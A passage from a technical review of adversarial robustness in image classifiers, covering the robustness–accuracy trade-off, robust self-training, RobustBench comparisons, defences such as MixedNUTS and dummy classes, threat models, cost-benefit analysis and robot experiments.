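where v is the part of the true coefficients that the extra examples reveal, w is the part that remains unknown, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The first term is never negative. The second can be negative, because learning one part can introduce errors elsewhere. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75.

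Small perturbations can have the same effect. In another example, the true function is a staircase and the learner fits the smoothest curve through a few points. Without perturbations, the curve is a straight line that follows the staircase closely. Adding perturbed copies of each point, with unchanged values, forces the curve to be flat near those points. The smoothest curve that does this is far from the staircase in regions with few points.

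The loss of accuracy disappears when the training examples cover every direction, or when the inputs vary equally and independently in all directions. So in this model the loss comes from too little data combined with a bias towards small coefficients that doesn't match the data.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples but reduced it when there were many. Both findings could be right, over different ranges of training set size. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that with more data the gap can first grow and then vanish if attacks are weak, but persists if attacks are strong enough to change the true label.

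### Robust self-training

The remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues analyse, robust self-training, uses extra images without labels:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the extra images.
3. Train a robust model on both sets.

One method considers all the models that fit the labelled data and whose predictions don't change under the permitted perturbations, then picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's. In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the chosen model provably has no more clean error than the standard model, and attacks don't increase its error. The true model is also among the candidates, so moving from the standard model to the closest candidate cannot take the predictions further from the truth.

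The same selection rule fixes the example with three coefficients. Of all the coefficients that fit both examples, (0.91, 0.09, 1) give predictions closest to the standard model's. Their average squared error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard model and 2.75 for the shortest coefficients.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images and tested the networks with a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255:

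| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With PGD training, the extra images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, to 91.8%, and robust accuracy by almost 13 points. Standard training also benefits from the extra images, reaching 96.4% clean accuracy with them. The gap in clean accuracy between the two methods therefore fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, which supports the view that limited data causes part of the gap but leaves more than half of it unexplained.

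The method also depends on how well the standard model labels the extra images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that the method mostly removed the trade-off in the staircase example, where a standard model learns a good approximation from a few labels. If a standard model mislabels photographs, the robust model would learn the same mistakes.

Robust training doesn't always reduce accuracy, even without extra data. Raghunathan and colleagues rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it slightly, in ten random ways, and trained on the worst of the ten. Clean accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for standard training, and robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Self-training raised clean accuracy further, to 95.8%, and robust accuracy to 75.1%.

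### Models that are too simple

The family of models can also cause a trade-off, however much data there is. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) gives an example in which each input value equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and the opposite of the label otherwise.

With 40,000 such values, a linear classifier that adds them up is right 99.997% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000, while its mean is only 800 away from zero, so the attack reverses almost every answer. Using fewer values doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier that uses a single value withstands the attack but is right only 51% of the time. With three values, clean accuracy rises to 51.5%, but robust accuracy falls to 13%, because under attack the classifier is right only if all three values match the label.

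Nakkiran proves that for linear classifiers that add up some subset of the values,

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ > 0 that doesn't depend on the number of values. As clean error approaches zero, robust error must therefore approach 100%. Yet a classifier that rounds each value before adding them up, as in the similar model of Schmidt and colleagues, is still 99.997% accurate under attack. The trade-off exists only among classifiers too simple to round.

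Rounding is simple, but a robust classifier may need to be far more complex. In Nakkiran's second example, much like the task of Bubeck and colleagues, the label can be read from a fragile value or computed with a robust rule. The robust classifier in their task is hard to find, but Nakkiran's is infeasible even to run, because its rule is a function that takes exponential time to compute. Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature, but notes that a function too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect on those networks.

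Mądry and colleagues' comparison of network sizes provides some support for this view. Making their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider raised clean accuracy after adversarial training by about eight points. The remaining gap to standard training is roughly as large, but the result doesn't show that even wider networks would close it.

### Redefining the robust target

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the drop in accuracy to the training objective. The usual adversarial loss compares a model's output at the altered input x′ with the label of the original input x. If the true class probabilities differ between x and x′, this loss penalises a model for predicting the correct probabilities at x′.

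Suppose the true probability of class +1 is 0.6 at x and 0.8 at x′. Pang and colleagues measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. Under this attack, a model that gives the true probabilities everywhere has an error of about 0.10 at x, while one that answers 0.6 throughout the neighbourhood has zero error there. The objective therefore favours a model whose probabilities vary less between nearby inputs than the true ones do.

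Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model with the truth at the same altered input:

E[ max over x′ near x of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ],

where p gives the true probabilities and q the model's. The error is zero when q = p, so robustness and accuracy agree by definition.

Nobody knows p for photographs, so training cannot minimise SCORE directly. However, if a distance metric replaces the KL divergence, SCORE differs from the usual robust error by at most a constant C, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual error therefore lowers SCORE at first. Once the usual error falls below C, lowering it further makes the model too smooth and SCORE rises again. Pang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting.

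In practice, they replace the KL divergence with the squared difference between probabilities. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and barely changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack (49.1% to 49.4%). With PGD training, clean accuracy stayed about the same and robust accuracy rose by one point. A larger network, trained with a million generated images and β = 3, reached 88.6% clean and 60.9% robust accuracy. With β = 6, its clean accuracy was 86.6% and its robust accuracy was almost the same, so the choice of β accounts for much of its high clean accuracy.

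The new definition doesn't remove the original problem. When Pang and colleagues test their networks, they assume that no permitted perturbation changes the true label, so the SCORE error rate equals the ordinary robust error rate. If the classes overlap, as in the Gaussian example, the Bayes classifier is perfect by the SCORE definition, but an attacker can still make it misclassify inputs it had classified correctly. Pang and colleagues also accept that limited data can cause a trade-off.

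### Directions that cost nothing to defend

The loss of accuracy also depends on the directions in which the attacker's budget is concentrated. Tanner and colleagues calculate the errors of linear classifiers when the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion. In their model, the label depends only on the input's component along one direction, θ₀, and some noise. The attacker may have a larger budget in some directions than in others.

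If the attack concentrates on directions perpendicular to θ₀, strong enough adversarial training removes the boundary error entirely. Any weight in those directions comes from estimation error, so removing it loses no useful signal. The blank pixels that Tanay and colleagues used to make a classifier fragile are one example. If the attack is along θ₀, defending against it also weakens the signal, and robust error is lowest at an intermediate training budget.

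When data had two blocks of equally useful features, one more robust than the other, shifting protection to the less robust block raised clean error and lowered boundary error. Tanner and colleagues found that protecting all directions equally was an effective defence, because it mainly affects the fragile features. If all features are of the same type, adversarial training has almost no effect on either error once there are many examples per dimension. So even linear classifiers can avoid part of the loss of accuracy, but some of it remains if the attacker can perturb the directions that determine the label.

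### How far the boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, allow any classifier and study how far the best robust decision boundary is from the Bayes classifier's. For two classes, they measure the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point in one classifier's region for a class lies from the other classifier's region for that class. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most of order √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, and at most of order ε if it is smooth.

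The difference arises because an attack acts nearly like a penalty of ε times the length of the boundary. Cutting a distance r off a sharp corner shortens the boundary, which reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to εr. It also misclassifies some inputs, which increases the error by an amount proportional to r³. The two effects balance when r is about √ε.

An earlier bound was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is almost 1 for any realistic budget in 3,072 dimensions. The exponents in the new bound don't depend on the dimension d, but the constant in front does. For smooth boundaries, the constant grows in proportion to d if the other properties of the data stay fixed, so the bound may still allow a large shift at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

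A bound on distance also does not bound test error, because the accuracy lost depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries and how much more likely one class is than the other there. The Gaussian example meets the theorem's conditions, yet its most robust classifier loses eight percentage points of clean accuracy.

The theorem requires both classes to occur on each side of the Bayes boundary, so it covers overlapping classes, whereas Yang and colleagues assume separated ones. It shows that even with overlap, the best robust classifier approaches the Bayes classifier as the allowed perturbation shrinks, which supports the case that robustness need not greatly reduce accuracy.

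The finite-data version needs roughly ε^(−Cd) examples in d dimensions, with C between 3/2 and 3. For ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and ε = 8/255, it is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰, so the guarantee is of no practical use for images. The smaller effective dimension of images doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, because the proof assumes the data fill a region of the full space.

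### What would decide the dispute

Both sides first need to agree on the correct answer for an altered image. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that overlap between classes limits certified accuracy, and distinguishes two definitions of robustness. Under the first, a classifier must label every neighbour of an input correctly. Under the second, it must label the input correctly and give every neighbour that same label. The definitions are equivalent if no permitted change alters the true class, but may differ near a boundary between classes.

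Measuring distances between more images can reveal overlap but cannot rule it out, because a closer pair might always turn up. Human performance would be more informative. If people classified both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images more accurately than the best standard network classifies clean ones, that would show that robustness need not reduce accuracy on this task. If people made more errors than the network on clean images, the network might be using fragile patterns that people ignore, as Tsipras and colleagues suggest.

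The most direct test would be to give standard and robust training the same images and keep increasing the amount of data and the size of the networks, with the attacker's budget fixed. The gap in clean accuracy should shrink towards zero if limited data or small models cause the loss, but level off above zero if accurate classification needs patterns that the attacker can erase.

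## The measured accuracy cost and what reduces it

Comparing the hundreds of published robust image classifiers with standard ones gives a rough version of that test. RobustBench, the usual record, is a public leaderboard that lists each robust model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. Its CIFAR-10 table includes only one standard model, so readers cannot easily tell how much accuracy the robust ones lost. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from the leaderboard with published accuracies of standard networks.

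### The size of the gap

The measured accuracy cost depends on the standard network chosen for comparison. Comparing with the most accurate one on record shows how far robust models are from the state of the art, but that network may also have a better architecture and far more training data. Comparing with a standard network of the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training. The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, against three of Bunzel's baselines. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but the dataset has 100 classes with only 500 training images each.

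| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Matched architecture | Median standard model | Best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |

Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best standard model available in the year the robust one appeared. This hardly changed the result, because the best standard models date from 2020 on CIFAR-10 and 2022 on ImageNet.

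These averages cover very different models. The largest gap on CIFAR-10, 54.8 points, is for a small network with certified training. Four of the 98 models in the ℓ∞ group have less than 2% robust accuracy, so their clean accuracy can't be used to measure how much robustness lowers accuracy. The ten most robust models in each ℓ∞ group better represent current methods. Their clean accuracy is on average 5.9 points below that of the best standard model on CIFAR-10, 21.2 points below on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 points below on ImageNet.

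### Problems with the matches

Many robust networks have architectures for which nobody has published a standard accuracy. Bunzel found a match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these matches are approximate. For example, a WideResNet-40-8 (40 layers, eight times the usual width) stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. With exact matches only, the mean gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet gap stays at 8.5 points because all its matches are exact.

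The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 also seems to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts the top CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched standard network, which implies 95.34% for that network. Bunzel gives exactly this accuracy for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it would be close to the record of 96.08%, whereas a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. The largest gap in the group, 34.48 points, also implies 95.34% for the standard network. The 14.0-point figure is therefore the better estimate, although it comes from only ten models.

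Differences in training data also distort the comparison. Many robust models are trained on millions of extra images, while the matched standard networks mostly use the original dataset. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that extra images help standard networks too. For robust models trained on extra images, the matched comparison therefore probably understates how much accuracy they lose by being robust.

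Comparison with the best standard model has the opposite problem. CoCa, which was trained on billions of outside images, holds the ImageNet record of 91.0%, but Bunzel gives the same figure as the best accuracy without extra data. Bunzel acknowledges that the labels for extra data may be unreliable.

### The current leaders

The CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel names as the most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks it second, because an attack better suited to the model lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The model is an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 with a component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. MeanSparse interferes with the gradient, so the stronger attack replaces the gradient with an approximation. Athalye and colleagues developed this technique against earlier defences.

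Without MeanSparse, the same network has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy and leads the table. MeanSparse also failed to help in the two other cases with such a retest, lowering robust accuracy from 71.1% to 68.9% on another CIFAR-10 network and from 42.7% to 42.3% on the network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. The CIFAR-100 network has 75.2% clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. It also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may also fall under a better-suited attack. A less robust network has the highest clean accuracy among the robust ImageNet models, at 81.5%.

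The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 table date from 2024. Many later papers compare small networks trained without extra images, where robust accuracy is still around 50%. In November 2026, Pan reported 50.45% for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast method, about half a point above the best earlier fast method. The method's weight resets mattered mainly for reliability, because about half the runs collapsed without them. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the best robust accuracy without extra data had risen by only about one point a year since 2018.

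### More images and larger networks

Most of the progress among the best-performing models came from data and scale. The table lists some of the main steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench records for each model.

| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
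| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| 2023 | 20 million synthetic | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The first row is the network of Mądry and colleagues. The 2019 result comes from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* by Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, who used a form of robust self-training. Both 2023 results come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by Wang, Pang and colleagues, who used images from diffusion models.

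These rows differ in several ways, but the leaderboard also contains closer comparisons. In 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra photographs. The photographs raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. This supports the view that a shortage of data causes much of the accuracy loss in adversarial training.

Network size had a different effect, raising robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Among networks trained on the same 100 million synthetic images in 2021, going from a small 18-layer network to a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 58.5% to 66.1%, but clean accuracy only from 87.4% to 88.7%. Of the two 2024 networks trained on 300 million images, the larger had 2.1 points more robust accuracy and 0.6 points more clean accuracy.

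The quality of synthetic images seems to matter more than their number. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million synthetic images in 2021 reached 87.3% clean and 60.7% robust accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues reported 91.1% and 63.4% for the same architecture with one million images from the newer diffusion models. The training recipes also differed, so the images may not account for the entire improvement.

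The diffusion models learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so those images contain enough information for at least 73.7% robust accuracy on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues obtained 47% with ordinary adversarial training. Generating millions of variations evidently helps a classifier extract information it would otherwise miss, but it takes a lot of computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues estimate that training a diffusion model for CIFAR-10 takes up to 30 hours on a data-centre processor, compared with about four hours on a consumer graphics card for a small robust classifier.

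### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The leading model of 2024 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic ones. They found that earlier record-holders had used computation inefficiently, and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise slowly with scale and level off at about 90%.

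Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small experiment, they estimated that human accuracy under attack would also be about 90%, because some of the images no longer clearly matched their original labels. If that is right, a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the true class, and some of the predictions that AutoAttack counts as errors are not wrong.

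The ceiling is extrapolated from networks that reached at most 74%, so a different training method or architecture might not follow the same curve. But no result on RobustBench has beaten the 2024 leader, so the prediction has not yet been seriously tested.

### Mixing a standard and a robust network

Instead of training one network to be both accurate and robust, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine the answers of two existing networks. The probability that the mixture gives to a class is

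(1 − α) · (standard network's probability) + α · (robust network's probability),

with α between 0.5 and 1. The method takes advantage of the fact that robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even if the right answers are for attacked images and the wrong ones for clean images.

The standard network contributes its full weight, 1 − α, to its top class. Suppose α = 0.8 and that class is "cat". If the robust network gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 30%, the mixture gives "dog" 0.40 and "cat" 0.44, so it outputs "cat". If the robust network gives "dog" 70% and "cat" 20%, the mixture gives "dog" 0.56 and "cat" 0.36, so it outputs "dog". In general, the mixture outputs the robust network's top class if that class leads by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 here. An attacker can make the standard network choose almost any class, but must still reduce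 the robust network's lead to below 0.25 to change the mixture's output.

Before mixing, Bai and colleagues transform the robust network's scores to widen the difference between its confident and uncertain answers. The transformation has three adjustable numbers, which a search over 512 combinations can set without retraining either network.

On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy was 0.9 points lower. On CIFAR-10, it had 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy.

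Turning the standard network's answer into an all-or-nothing vote removes its gradient, which could make an ordinary attack fail, so Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to get around this. Robust accuracy was only slightly lower under the adapted attack than under the default one, at 69.71% rather than 70.08% on CIFAR-10 and 41.80% rather than 41.91% on CIFAR-100. The small difference is reassuring, although the designers of a defence may miss attacks that an outsider would find.

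MixedNUTS reduces the loss of clean accuracy in practice but doesn't show that the trade-off is avoidable. On images where the robust network has low confidence, the mixture relies on the standard network and remains easy to attack. It loses little robust accuracy because the robust network would have misclassified many of those images under attack anyway. In the Gaussian example, where a trade-off is unavoidable, a classifier can also gain clean accuracy while losing little robust accuracy.

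### Dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues question the requirement that a clean image and its attacked version share a class. Up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images fooled networks from all four training methods they compared. They took this as a sign that the requirement is too strict. Their method, DUCAT, gives every class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class network has 20 outputs. During training, they label a clean image of a dog as 75% "dog" and 25% "dummy dog", and an attacked one as "dummy dog". When the network is in use, a final step converts "dummy dog" back to "dog".

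Adding this to PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 88.8% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%. Gains of this size on both measures, without extra data, would have been strong evidence that the trade-off came from the training objective.

But AutoAttack was a poor test of this defence. It is designed to make some other output score higher than "dog", and the easiest one is usually "dummy dog", which the final step converts back to "dog". To cause a real error, an attack must push a third class above both. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces an attack that lowers both scores at once and concentrates on whichever is currently higher.

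| CIFAR-10 training method | AutoAttack, without dummy classes | AutoAttack, with dummy classes | DAWA, with dummy classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.7% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| MART | 46.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Consistency training | 47.7% | 57.2% | 31.3% |

Dummy classes made the network less robust under PGD adversarial training and two variants of it, consistency training and MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images. On the PGD version, DAWA reduced accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. The results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with robust accuracy for the PGD version falling from 25.2% to 10.6%.

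Wang, Liu and colleagues assumed that attackers would know the network's weights but not which dummy belongs to which class, because the final conversion is not part of the network. This secrecy is weak because the network learned to divide its probability between a class and its dummy on clean images, so an attacker could probably identify the pairs from its outputs.

They did try attacks aimed at randomly chosen classes, which were less effective than ordinary attacks. But those attacks ran for only ten steps and had to reach one particular class, whereas DAWA can succeed with any wrong class that is easy to reach.

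### Robust Alignment

A more modest attempt changes only how the network learns. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the decision boundary that an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, is enough to fool the network. Weakening the attack on these images during training improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust.

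The method therefore uses weaker attacks on images near the boundary. It also adds a penalty based on two randomly altered copies of each image, such as different crops. Training attacks both copies and blends the results. The network's prediction for this blend should match the blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. The aim is for the network's internal representation to change gradually as the perturbation grows, as long as its final answer stays the same.

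On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 from 82.9% to 83.7% and its robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. When added to a stronger training method on a similar network, it raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. On a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy barely changed and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the networks with PGD of up to 100 steps, with an attack based on differences between class scores, and with default AutoAttack, but not with an attack designed for their method. That omission matters less than it did for dummy classes, because the trained network is an ordinary classifier with no extra outputs or final conversion. The gains are believable but small. They support the idea that standard adversarial training loses some accuracy unnecessarily, but most of the loss remains.

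### Whether the trend favours an avoidable cost

On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy have improved together. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy, while the 2024 leader has 93.7% and 73.7%. Most of the earlier network's loss of clean accuracy was avoidable, because if robustness alone had caused it, a much more robust network should have lost at least as much.

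The remaining gap is harder to interpret. The 2024 leader's clean accuracy is 1.1 points below that of the standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, 2.7 below that of the standard network Raghunathan and colleagues trained with extra images, and 5.8 below that of the best standard model. Clean accuracy is also improving more slowly. Between 2023 and 2024, the leading single networks gained three points of robust accuracy but only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, despite using six times as many synthetic images. This slowdown could be an early sign of an unavoidable cost, or it could reflect training settings that favour robustness.

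Bartoldson and colleagues' human evaluation results give some support to the idea that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If a change of 8/255 can make some CIFAR-10 images ambiguous even to people, the classes are not completely separate at that budget, and the proofs that robustness reduces accuracy may apply to those images.

On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, according to Bunzel. The best standard accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period, so the gap narrowed from 25 points to about 14. Better architectures account for some of this improvement. The large gap on CIFAR-100 could come from having few images per class, but telling similar classes apart might also depend more on patterns that an attacker can erase.

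The trend so far suggests that most of the accuracy loss is avoidable, at least on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-94-16 trained on the same 300 million synthetic images would give a much better measure of how much accuracy is still lost to robustness there.

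## Whether worst-case training addresses the right threat

Adversarial training is not worth even a small loss of accuracy if attackers never make the changes it defends against. Most research on robustness assumes that the attacker receives a randomly chosen test image and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Researchers disagree about whether any real system faces this threat.

### The case for studying small perturbations

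Exact rules make it possible to refute a claim of robustness. Mądry and colleagues specified which changes their MNIST network should withstand, so anyone could search for one that broke it. A claim to withstand "realistic attacks" would have been much harder to disprove. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 defences that later tests found less robust than their inventors had reported.

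Small perturbation budgets also make testing easier. Testing a classifier on altered images requires knowing their true labels. If a change is too small to alter the class, the image keeps its original label and nobody has to check it by hand. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

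Robustness to small changes is also a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make every permitted small change and some larger ones can do at least as much damage, so robust accuracy can't rise as the perturbation set grows. If a network has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, it also has 0% against any attacker who can make those changes and others. This doesn't apply to attackers who can't make the small changes, such as someone who paints a road sign but doesn't control the individual pixels in a car's camera.

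### Attackers with more freedom

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker had to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. The attackers they did find had looser restrictions:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The content of a particular input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| A normal appearance | Wearing a disguise that fools face recognition while guards watch |
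| A message or function | Sending spam, or malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. Norms don't capture such changes well. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

Even where a small perturbation would work, an attacker may have an easier option. Papers on adversarial examples often warn that a subtly altered stop sign could make a self-driving car crash, but an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

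An attacker's simplest alternative is to submit unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier because it lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network has 95.2% clean accuracy, so an attacker would need about 21 random images on average to find an error. Their adversarially trained network has 87.3% clean accuracy, which reduces the average to about eight.

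Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with its treatment of this attack and says so in the same paper. He argues that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them. The fast gradient sign method finds an error near almost any image an attacker chooses, whereas searching through unmodified images finds only the ones the model already misclassifies. That difference matters to someone who needs to get a particular image past a filter.

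### When a robust model is worth its cost

Many organisations may have cheaper ways to deal with attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that attacks are often too unlikely, or other defences too good, to justify a robust model. They compare the expected number of errors with and without one. Suppose a standard model has accuracy A and every attack on it succeeds, while a robust model has accuracy A − z on all inputs, attacked or not. If attacks make up a share p of the inputs and all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

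z = A · p.

With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile.

Real robust models also fail under some attacks. If a robust model withstands a share r of them, the break-even condition becomes

p · r = (1 − p) · z.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network has 73.7% robust accuracy and is 5.8 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard network. It would make fewer errors overall than the standard network only if more than about 7% of inputs were attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, in which the threshold for preferring a robust model was 7.1%.

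The result changes if errors under attack cost more than ordinary ones. A bank can often recover money it lent by mistake, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the same CIFAR-10 network reaches its break-even point when about one input in 1,270 is an attack. The decision therefore depends mostly on how often attacks occur and how much they cost, which accuracy benchmarks don't measure.

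Raff and colleagues also say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. That is far above the roughly eightfold increase per update for seven-step PGD, although larger networks and millions of extra images would raise the total further.

Their alternatives include restricting who can query a model, retraining it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of its predictions, which also gives an estimate of how common attacks are. In one case they describe, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. Registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been a better defence than a more robust face recogniser.

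Developers cannot always restrict access to a model. Anyone could buy Cylance's antivirus software and study it, and researchers found that they could get malware past it by adding strings from the product's list of safe files, much as spammers add words from legitimate mail. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable defences in this case. They also recommend these methods for the riskiest models of governments, banks, and companies that supply models many others build on.

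They used their own judgement to estimate how likely each type of attack is, and a list of publicly known incidents will miss attacks that nobody noticed. They also expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### A net loss in robots

Experiments with robots can directly test what a loss of accuracy does in practice. For *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network reads hand gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another maps laser scanner readings to one of seven movements.

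For the scanner network, they generalised adversarial training from small neighbourhoods of training examples to arbitrary sets of inputs, called safety domains. Training minimises

average loss on the data + λ · average over domains D of the highest loss in D.

Each domain contains scans with an object less than 20 cm ahead of the robot, where driving forward counts as an error. Level 1 covers objects that at least three neighbouring laser rays detect, level 2 requires detection by only one ray, and level 3 also allows a wider range of readings from the other rays. Interval bound propagation provided guarantees for the networks.

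| Training | Validation accuracy | Test scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

An attack could make the standard network drive the robot forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it, yet that network was the only one that completed every scenario. The failures at levels 1 and 2 all happened while the robot was driving forward, in situations close to those the safety domains cover.

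The gesture network showed a similar pattern. It misread two gestures after standard training, two after adversarial training with a budget of one brightness level, and 18 with a budget of two levels. But the researchers had only 1,825 training images and retrained only the last few layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Those layers may not be able to compensate for fragile features learned by earlier layers, so this was a hard test for adversarial training.

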